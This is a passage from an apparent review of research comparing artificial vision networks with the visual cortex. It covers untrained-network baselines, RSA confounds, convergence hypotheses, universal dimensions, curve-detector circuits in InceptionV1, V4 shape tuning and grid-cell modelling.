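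In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested how well architecture alone can predict activity in the visual cortex. They built untrained convolutional, fully connected and transformer networks, widened the last layer to a very large number of random features, and fit those features to the brain data with regression. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the widest convolutional networks in some cases rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting monkey IT. For human fMRI, they came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher ones. The fully connected and transformer networks improved much less with width.

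Width, then, could not have been the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the ReLUs, predictions got much worse and extra width no longer helped. Predictions also got worse when they scrambled the pixels so that each filter took in scattered points instead of a patch. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, describe the network's structure as an inductive bias, a tendency toward certain solutions that a design has before any training on data.

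A linear classifier sorted scenes far less accurately with features from the best of these untrained networks than with AlexNet's. A network can therefore predict IT about as well as AlexNet does while performing poorly at recognition, the task that was supposed to have made AlexNet brain-like.

Some of this success may come from the number of features that the regression can combine. Yerxa and colleagues tested this by limiting the regression to fewer and fewer units, from 1,000 down to 5. Trained and untrained AlexNets were generally easiest to tell apart when the regression had only a few units. In V1, the untrained network came close to the label-trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units for each cell. Training therefore seems to make individual units more informative about the brain, and the usual encoding score partly hides this.

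Calling a network "untrained" can also mislead, because its architecture may have been chosen using brain data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to select architectures for how well they matched the brain. With random weights, the selected networks matched the brain better than trained classifiers did, under both regression and RSA.

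### Reversals in V1

Some studies even found that training worsens a network's match to V1. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 tiny photographs and used RSA to compare it with fMRI recordings from three people. In V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. If training does reduce the match to V1, the match cannot come from learning.

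The result turned out to depend on the size of the test pictures. The networks had learned from pictures 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used pictures 224 pixels wide. Leutenegger's *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) tested the same networks at six sizes. The untrained network had no advantage at 32 pixels (a difference of −0.001) but led by 0.030 at 224 pixels. Most of the change came from the trained network, whose score fell by half. The lead persisted when Leutenegger shrank the larger pictures to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so their extra detail does not explain it.

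In a control from the same paper, describing each picture by its average brightness alone gave a match to V1 of 0.054, as good as the best network's. A high rank in this comparison therefore requires very little resemblance to V1.

A third paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026), traced the advantage to a step in preparing the data. Every voxel has its own average level of response, and unless these averages are subtracted, they can make the responses to different images look similar in RSA. Suppose that one image changes the activity of three voxels by (1, −2, 1) and another by (−1, 2, −1). These responses are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the voxels' average levels are (10, 0, −10) and are not subtracted, the patterns become (11, −2, −9) and (9, 2, −11), and their correlation is 0.94.

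When Leutenegger subtracted the shared profile from the recordings, the untrained network's lead fell from 0.030 to 0.005. Standardising the network's units instead put the trained network slightly ahead. Of 28 distinct analyses, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. In a larger dataset from eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under the standard normalisation, but the untrained network led in all eight people when Leutenegger deliberately left the shared profile in.

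In a regression fitted to the network's features, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets. This removes the best evidence that training makes a network less like V1, but gives little support to the claim that training makes it more like V1, because simple measures of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any network in that regression, trained or not. Yerxa and colleagues likewise found that training with labels improved the prediction of V1 only modestly, and that filters designed by hand for V1 did considerably better than any learned network.

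Training has a more consistent effect in higher areas. In LOC, a region of the human brain that responds to objects, Leutenegger's trained network scored higher than the untrained one in all 36 combinations of settings, though the difference was clear in only 20. The learning rule seemed to matter less. Three rules that neuroscientists consider more plausible than backpropagation gave LOC scores statistically indistinguishable from backpropagation's, even though the resulting networks were much less accurate. All the LOC scores were close to zero, so real differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

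The claim that learning makes networks resemble the brain therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline. Engineers copied convolution from biology, so by Lindsay's rule only a convolutional network's gain from training, not the score it achieves untrained, can be evidence that brain and network arrived at the same solution. That gain makes up about two thirds of the final score in DINOv3, a transformer, but it may be small when a very wide convolutional network is compared with monkey IT. Yet after enough training, convolutional networks and transformers predict the monkey recordings about equally well. A likely reason is that convolution builds in facts about images that a transformer has to learn, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Both are facts about the visual world that a network can learn without human labels.

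## What differently built networks share with each other and with the brain

Convolutional networks and transformers have very different designs, yet after enough training they predict neural recordings from monkeys about equally well. They may have learned the same features of images. Squid and people both have eyes with a lens, though their last common ancestor had none, and biologists take this as evidence that a lens is a good way to form an image. Similarly, a feature that appears in networks with different designs, tasks and starting weights probably comes from the visual world more than from any one design. Brains adapted to the same world, so they may have learned the feature too.

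As in the surveys, however, the networks are not fully independent cases. They may share some features because they have training photographs or components in common.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows cast by events in the world.

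John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the related natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the physical world lends itself to certain summaries of its details, such as "tree" or "temperature", so many different kinds of mind and machine will learn roughly the same concepts.

Huh and colleagues compared networks by their nearest neighbours. For each picture i, they listed the k pictures that evoke the most similar activity in network A, made the same list for network B, and computed

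score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled each other, while weaker ones varied more. The researchers also compared vision networks with language models that read the pictures' captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16. With k = 10, fewer than two of a picture's ten neighbours were on both lists, although chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

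"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can serve them all, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

They also prove a result about an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. It does this best when the inner product of their two patterns of activity (multiply matching units and add up the products) equals, apart from a constant,

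log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a whippet is in view 1% of the time, a dog lead is in view 1% of the time, and both are in view 0.5% of the time, they appear together 50 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.9. If they were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, the captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. A network trained on the captions and one trained on the pictures must therefore learn the same table of inner products.

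Real captions break this condition because they leave out most of what a picture contains. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot come to represent information in the same way if only one of them receives it. The problem is smaller for two vision networks, or for a network and an eye. Even if the condition held, the result would fix only the inner products. Rotating all of a network's patterns together changes its units' responses without changing any inner product, so the two networks would be weakly aligned but need not have matching units, let alone matching steps.

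Huh and colleagues credit the likeness between brains and networks to the visual world they share. But they also mention that engineers often try to imitate human abilities, which could make networks human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Dimensions that recur across networks

A single score for each pair of networks does not show which features they share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, therefore examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity one at a time. They used principal component analysis to divide each layer's activity into uncorrelated dimensions, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. Then they tried to predict each dimension's value for 872 photographs from the activity of another network. They repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median correlation:

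universality(d) = median(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, …, r_{d,m}).

A dimension's brain similarity is the average of eight correlations, each measuring how well one person's fMRI activity predicts that dimension. Because each dimension is scored separately, a network does not score higher just for having many features, as it can with an encoding score, which measures how well the network's features predict brain activity.

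The researchers tested three sets of trained networks and one set of untrained ones. The table shows how strongly universality correlated with brain similarity.

| Networks | What differed | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s | Random starting weights | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Training task | 0.68 | 0.32 |
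| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random weights | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, so they were specific to one network and hard to find in the brain. A small group scored high on both. Hardly any dimensions were brain-like without also being universal, so the details of a network's architecture or task contributed little to its similarity to the brain. Most of the nine training tasks used no labels, which counts against the idea that the shared dimensions come from imitating people.

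The control for variance rank is important because universal dimensions tend to have large variance, and such dimensions may be easier to predict from other systems. Comparing dimensions of similar rank roughly halved the correlations. Variance therefore explains much, but not all, of the link between universality and brain similarity.

The correlation between universality and brain similarity was highest in untrained networks. However, their brain similarity rose slowly with universality and stayed much lower than in trained networks, where it rose steeply among the most universal dimensions. The high correlation therefore does not show that learning is irrelevant, because a correlation shows only that two scores rise together, not how high they get.

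Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal dimensions from the next-to-last layer of networks trained on different tasks. These dimensions grouped pictures into meaningful categories, such as people, food, animals and sports. Similarities between pictures computed from these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities computed from written captions. The correlation was 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks, which mainly tracked broad gradients of light, and 0.00 for the least universal dimensions of trained networks.

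Language models also show that not every resemblance between networks comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models that shared the transformer design and found that training made them less similar. Average similarity, measured by CKA, fell from 0.864 in untrained models to 0.612 in trained ones.

Chen and Bonner also reduced each trained network to its 10 most universal dimensions, and then to 5, and compared it with visual cortex using RSA. The match improved slightly. In Bonner's earlier work with Elmoznino, by contrast, layers that varied in more directions predicted the brain better. The results probably differ because RSA depends mostly on the dimensions with the largest variance, while a regression can also use those with small variance. Chen and Bonner's result is therefore strong evidence that a few universal dimensions produce the similarity that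 RSA measures, but weak evidence that visual cortex has only a few dimensions.

fMRI averages over so many cells that it may also miss some dimensions the brain shares with networks. Whether a dimension counts as universal depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share that feature, though it would have little to do with the brain. In a preliminary test, networks trained separately on objects, scenes, faces or places still shared some dimensions, and those were again the most brain-like.

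### What the shared dimensions represent

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, asked people what the shared dimensions were about. They showed 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 networks, and made a table S of how similarly each network's next-to-last layer responded to each pair of pictures. They then approximated the table as

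S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row for each picture and 50 columns, the network's dimensions. No entry in W can be negative, so the dimensions can add to a similarity but cannot cancel each other out. This tends to make each dimension pick out a recognisable group of pictures, such as animals.

The researchers paired the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network and measured how well each pair agreed, correcting for the agreement that remained after shuffling the pictures. The resulting universality scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network gave an agreement of about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension was well below the practical maximum.

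Online participants looked at the pictures that scored highest on 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones but in only 4% of the most universal ones. They described 80% of the most universal dimensions as wholly or partly about meaning rather than appearance. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% came from differences between pictures of the same kind of object, such as colour or viewpoint. These results support the hope that people will be able to understand the features that recur across networks.

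How universal a network's dimensions were barely correlated with its number of weights (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Architecture had no significant effect among 64 networks trained on ImageNet, and neither did training on a larger version of ImageNet.

In one comparison of 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same pictures, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. All of them scored well below the typical network in the survey, probably because each had learned one narrow task. A newer version of *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored slightly above 0.10. Networks of many designs can learn the shared dimensions, but they seem to need varied experience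 to do so.

Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted monkey IT better (a correlation of 0.74) and came closer to human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Within each network, Mahner and colleagues compared the more universal half of the dimensions with the rest. The more universal half predicted IT better and matched people's choice of the odd one out 42% of the time, against 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The newer version reports that the links with IT and with human judgements persist after controlling for how well the dimensions separate kinds of object, and that further training on human similarity judgements made eight of nine networks more universal.

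Human data therefore moves networks towards what they already have in common. This could be because people and networks learned the same structure from the world, or because most of these networks learned from collections organised around human categories, which would make what they share partly human already. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects. Excluding whole families of networks changed the ranking little, but any influence common to all the families would remain.

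### Whether better networks resemble each other more

The finding that accuracy is irrelevant to universality conflicts with the Platonic hypothesis and with the results of Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026). In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, they chose the most accurate network in their collection as a reference and measured how well it and each of the other networks predicted each other. Networks closer to the reference by this measure were more accurate and predicted human fMRI recordings better.

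All three properties were linked to local intrinsic dimension, which measures how many ways activity can vary among similar pictures. Suppose you draw a small sphere around one picture's pattern of activity and count the other patterns inside. If doubling the radius doubles the count, the dimension is 1, and if it quadruples the count, the dimension is 2. The researchers estimated it from the distances T₁ to T_K between a pattern and its K nearest neighbours,

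m = [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ log(T_K / T_j) ]⁻¹,

with j running from 1 to K − 1, and averaged the result over pictures. Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate, closer to the reference and better at predicting the brain. Larger networks tended to have a lower local dimension, as did networks trained on more pictures.

This is compatible with the opposite trend that Elmoznino and Bonner found, because they measured the whole spread of a layer's activity. A ribbon crumpled into a ball is two-dimensional at any point but extends in all three dimensions of space. A network's activity could likewise have few dimensions locally but spread across many overall. In the new study, estimates over larger neighbourhoods were less closely related to accuracy or to the match with the brain.

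The disagreement with Mahner and colleagues probably comes from what each study counted as convergence. Resembling the single most accurate network is different from having dimensions that recur across 162 networks. Most of the analyses by Yu and colleagues also used one family of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt, which included the reference network. When they added three other designs, the correlations weakened but remained significant. Networks still resembled members of their own family much more than outsiders, so some of the apparent convergence is similarity within a family.

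### Correcting for similarity that arises by chance

Larger networks can also look more alike even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to two causes, one of which is width. If two layers have d units each and all the units respond independently and at random to n pictures, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d) instead of 0, or about 0.5 with 1,024 units and 1,024 pictures. Correlations between units in real layers lower the figure, but it still rises with width.

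The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pictures so that each pattern in one network was paired with the pattern for a random picture in the other. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times. If only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold τ, the corrected score is

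(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. Before the correction, CKA correlated with the language model's quality at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. Agreement about nearest neighbours still correlated with quality at about 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's pupil, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement or the distances. Since Huh and colleagues had based their main comparisons on nearest neighbours, much of their evidence still holds.

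The correction is less of a problem for the studies of universal dimensions. Mahner and colleagues had already corrected their scores by shuffling, and Chen and Bonner tested every prediction on photographs left out of the fitting, where unrelated features score about zero. The correction is more of a problem for the survey by Shen and colleagues, because it used CKA to compare hundreds of networks of different widths with the brain.

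Agreement about neighbours may be less precise than it sounds. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) quotes Alexei Efros, who advised three of the Platonic paper's four authors and thinks they are wrong. One of his objections is that the Wikipedia pictures they used contain much the same information as their captions.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis with far more pictures. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbours of a whippet may be whatever dogs happen to be there, so two networks can agree for lack of alternatives. Among millions, a vision network can find a dog in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same breed. The neighbour score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs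 of the same kind, such as two vision networks, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision networks therefore share much finer detail with each other than with language models, and the comparison between vision networks matters more for the visual system.

A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes that convergence is only local. It argues that earlier comparisons confused whether agreement is local or global with whether it concerns relations or distances. The paper measures global agreement about relations using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the pictures. After correction for chance, the share of links that two networks had in common rose with the networks' size, much as agreement about neighbours did.

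They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At a moderate setting, a link 10% longer in one network than in the other counted for 0.39 instead of 1. Local agreement fell to 39% of its former value and global agreement to 35%, and the advantage of larger networks began to shrink. So the networks are much more alike in which pictures they group together than in how far apart they place them.

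The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always links each picture to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, so the correlation of 0.97 between the two measures across pairs of networks is unsurprising. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

### Different computations around a shared core

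Vision networks with different designs seem to share a core of features, many of which represent the kinds of things in a picture, and these are also the features most similar to the brain's. But the core is a small part of each network. Most of the dimensions that Chen and Bonner examined were specific to one network. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to its contribution to the network's own table of similarities (a correlation of 0.08), so the network-specific dimensions shaped that table as much as the shared ones did. The contravariance theorems don't show that the remaining dimensions are shared, because they establish that units match only when the layers already match closely.

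Networks could also reach the shared features by different steps. Chen and Bonner used regression to predict a dimension from all of another network's layers at once, so a feature counted as shared even if one network computed it early and the other late. Mahner and colleagues examined only the next-to-last layer, which holds the result of nearly all the processing but not the steps that produced it.

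Matching values also do not guarantee that a feature means the same thing in two systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the Platonic hypothesis, argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show shared meaning. Two different features, like the whippet's outline and coat, will match if they always occur together in the test photographs.

Model metamers suggest that networks do not all compute shared features from the pixels in the same way. A metamer that matches a natural photograph at one stage of a network must also match it on any universal dimensions at that stage, yet people and other networks usually fail to recognise metamers from late stages. Networks that represent a feature similarly in ordinary photographs can therefore represent it differently in other images.

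## Comparisons of single units and circuits, and interventions on the brain

Two systems can have similar activity without taking the same steps, so some researchers compare their parts. They can read every weight in a network, and they can record from single cells in an animal and change those cells' activity. A network and a brain share a *response* if a unit in one and a cell in the other react to the same things, such as an edge at a certain angle. They share a *circuit* if they also produce that response from the same kinds of input, combined in the same way. Researchers have found many shared responses but much less evidence of shared circuits, mainly because they know little about the detailed wiring of cortex.

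### Edge detectors

The edge filters in a network's first layer are the most familiar shared response. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by Chris Olah and several collaborators, describes how InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and also known as GoogLeNet, uses them. Its first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and units that detect contrasts between colours, as did the first layer of every other vision network the team had examined.

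The Gabor filters usually come in pairs, in which the weights of one are the negatives of the other's. One fires for an edge that is dark on the left, and the other for an edge that is dark on the right. Units in the second layer, which the team calls complex Gabors, add the two together. If the first filter's total is z, the sum is

ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|,

which is large for an edge at the right angle, whichever side is dark. (The difference network used the same arithmetic to compute XOR.) Complex Gabors also take input from several filters with similar angles, so they tolerate small shifts in the edge's position, as complex cells in V1 do.

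This is close to the circuit that Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells in 1962, and the network learned its weights through training. But the brain's wiring is more complicated, since some complex cells also receive direct input from the lateral geniculate nucleus. Engineers had also supplied the layers and the ReLUs, which make adding up edge filters an obvious way to get such a response.

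### How a network builds a curve detector

The best-studied circuit in a vision network detects curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in a later layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds most to a curved edge at a particular orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Together, the ten units cover most orientations.

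To check whether one of these units detects curves, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how the unit had responded. Patches with a clear or imperfect curve accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity, and some of the other patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The team also drew artificial curves, which raised the activity as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could alter the response by several standard deviations, so the unit is not a fully reliable curve detector.

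The network builds the detector over five layers:

1. Gabor filters respond to short edges.
2. Complex Gabors respond to the same edges regardless of which side is dark.
3. Line detectors and very small curve detectors combine edges that lie end to end.
4. Early curve detectors combine those lines and small curves. They still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
5. The final curve detectors combine early curves and lines, and no longer have that weak opposite response.

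In the last step, each curve detector looks at a 5-by-5 grid of positions. Leaving out the lines, its total is

z = b + Σₖ Σₚ Wₖ(p) aₖ(p),

where aₖ(p) is the activity at position p of the early detector for orientation k, Wₖ(p) is the weight on it, and b is a constant. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, show what these weights look like. For an early detector with the same orientation as the final one, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve. For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

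Suppose, to simplify, that the arc crosses five positions, that the weights are +1 for the matching orientation and −1 for the opposite one, and that b is −3. A complete matching curve, with an activity of 1 at each position, gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the unit fires. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2 − 3 = −1, and a complete curve facing the opposite way gives −5 − 3 = −8. The ReLU turns both into 0. The final detector therefore checks for a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc, and pieces that bend the opposite way lower its total. The detectors for other orientations use rotated copies of the same weights.

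In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by building a curve-detecting network and setting its weights by hand. Its units responded to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations much as the learned units did. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, says the circuit has about 50,000 weights and that the handmade version handled colours and textures less well. The researchers had understood the main steps of the computation, though not every detail.

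Many units are harder to understand. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The network also has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads its signal over units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves units, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. If a network spreads a feature over many units, a search for single units that match single brain cells will miss it.

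Researchers now try to separate such mixtures using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity x as a combination of a few items from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The entries of z are called features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors, which people had missed when examining one unit at a time.

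### Whether other networks use the same circuit

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues applied the idea of universality to circuits as well as features. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on pictures of places, but had not yet shown that these networks share a circuit. They called their evidence "anecdotal" and said that researchers would need to identify the same features, not just correlated ones such as fur texture and dogs' bodies, in several layers of several networks. Researchers would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects those features.

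*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) came closer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers (DINOv2, CLIP and one trained with labels), and people examined 6,600 of the features. In the label-trained transformer, early features included curve detectors that together covered all angles. The researchers traced which earlier features activated one of its more complex curve detectors. Colour contrasts fed into a line detector, lines fed into a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves fed into the complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order, although its design is very different.

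The researchers also tested whether the traced connections had real effects. When they reset a circuit's features in one layer to their typical values, the circuit's later features lost 54.5% of their activity on average, compared with 35.6% in randomly chosen circuits. The method averages each feature over all positions and leaves out the details of attention, so it cannot show whether the transformer arranges its inputs along an arc as InceptionV1 does. The two networks share the component features and their order, which is only part of a circuit. There may be few sensible ways to detect a curve, because it is a chain of short edges, but there could be far more ways to recognise a whippet.

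Tests on language models have had mixed results. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1–5% of units recurred across copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. Comparisons using sparse autoencoders showed much more similarity. But models with the same design that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2) from different random weights could develop qualitatively different circuits, so training does not always lead to the same steps, even when the task is fully specified.

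### Curves and solid shapes in V4

Many cells in the monkey's area V4 respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* looked for similar units in AlexNet by testing it with the simple shapes neuroscientists had used on V4. Many units in the middle and deeper layers had the same kind of preference and kept it when the shape moved. This is a convincing example of a shared response because AlexNet had never seen such shapes in training and the monkeys had never seen ImageNet.

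V4 may also share one of the networks' quirks. Curve detectors in many networks respond more strongly if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. *Curve Detectors* mentions an experiment in which researchers searched for the image that most excited a V4 cell, and one of the best was a circular shape with lines sticking out. A shared preference for these lines is stronger evidence than a shared preference for curves, because it is less obviously useful, but this evidence comes from one cell.

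V4 also represents solid shape. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (2021), Srinath and colleagues report that about half of the V4 cells they recorded responded more to three-dimensional shapes, conveyed by cues such as shading and reflections, than to flat ones. This was surprising because neuroscientists had treated V4 as an area for flat patterns for almost 50 years. AlexNet's third layer had a similar mix of preferences for flat and solid shapes. The researchers suggest that evolution and training may have found the same computational advantage. The comparison again showed a shared response, but at least some of the inputs differ, because the monkeys could also use the difference between the views from their two eyes, which a network trained on single photographs never receives.

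Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) write in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* that "almost nothing is known" about the steps that lead from the edge signals in V1 to the shape signals in V4. Nobody can yet compare InceptionV1's five steps with a diagram of the corresponding steps in cortex.

Several proposed circuits fit the recordings. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares two models of V4. HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream, detects shapes directly from edges, while SparseShape first computes which way each piece of outline bends. On shapes left out of the fitting, the median correlations with V4 cells were 0.57 for HMAX and 0.60 for SparseShape. The paper gives other reasons for preferring SparseShape, including that HMAX responds the same way wherever a shape lies in the cell's field of view, while V4 cells do not.

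*The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* proposes another intermediate step, using endstopped cells, which respond to a short edge but not to a long one. A curve soon bends away from the cell's preferred angle, so the cell responds to it as it would to a short edge. The model's units behaved like V4 cells when the researchers compared them with recordings from 75 cells. Matching V4's responses is evidently not enough to identify its wiring.

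Chen and colleagues use AlexNet to generate hypotheses about that wiring. They traced how units in its third layer depend on units in the second, and how those depend on the edge filters in the first. This suggested that V4 cells for solid shape should depend almost entirely on coarse patterns of light and dark, while cells for flat shape should depend more on colour contrast. They have begun testing this in V4. If the prediction holds, it will support one aspect of the proposed circuit, namely which inputs matter.

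### Components of the brain's response

Researchers rarely have recordings from single cells in people, but they can look for groups of voxels that respond together. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) did this to explain why encoding scores had suggested that networks trained to recognise objects match all three streams of the visual system about equally well. Such networks should resemble the ventral stream more than the dorsal stream, which guides actions, or the lateral stream, which deals with movement and social information.

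Marvi and colleagues suspected the measures. Both a regression and RSA can give the same result after a rotation that mixes all the units together, so neither depends on what individual units prefer. Their alternative, *sparse component alignment*, starts by splitting the fMRI responses D into 20 components:

D ≈ RW,

where R holds each component's response to each image and W shows how much each voxel contributes. No entry can be negative, and most are small. In the ventral stream, this produced components for faces, places, bodies, food and text, although nobody had told the method to look for them. The researchers then asked, for every pair of images, whether the same component responded most strongly to both. Two portraits would usually share a component, while a portrait and a kitchen would not. They averaged the answers over 50 runs, made the same kind of table for a network, and correlated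 the two. These are the scores for a trained AlexNet:

| Measure | Ventral stream | Lateral stream | Dorsal stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding score | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The encoding score does not show the ventral stream's advantage, and RSA shows it less clearly than the new measure. The other networks, including some trained without labels, gave similar results.

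Marvi and colleagues show that the network and the brain group images in similar ways at a coarse level. They conclude that network units and cells in the ventral stream have similar preferences, but this is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. When they matched the components of brain and network one to one, the similarity was only modest in all three streams. Each component also combines many voxels, so it cannot show what single cells prefer. The study did not examine how either system groups the images.

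### Grid cells and the choice of model

Research on navigation gives a reason to be careful even when a network's units respond like neurons. Grid cells, which lie in a brain area next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places that form a regular triangular grid. Several groups trained networks to track their position from their speed and direction, found units that behaved like grid cells, and inferred that the task explains why brains have grid cells.

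*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested that inference by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. The networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like units. The exceptions depended on the outputs that the researchers trained the network to produce, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that one gets grid cells by choosing and fine-tuning these outputs for that purpose. The resulting units still lacked important properties of real grid cells, and the required outputs may not be biologically plausible. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) also reports that very few networks produced grid-like activity without such constraints. A follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concludes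 that real grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that learning a task is enough to produce the brain's solution. It also shows how researchers can unintentionally build a resemblance to the brain into a network by adjusting the model until the expected cells appear. If only the successful settings had been published, readers could not have known how unusual those settings were.

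This worry applies to some vision results more than others. Edge filters appear in nearly every vision network, and engineers usually train those networks for reasons unrelated to V1. Curve detectors also recur in many designs. The evidence for solid-shape units comes from AlexNet alone and would be more convincing if researchers trained many networks and counted how often such units appear.

### Responses that unfold over time

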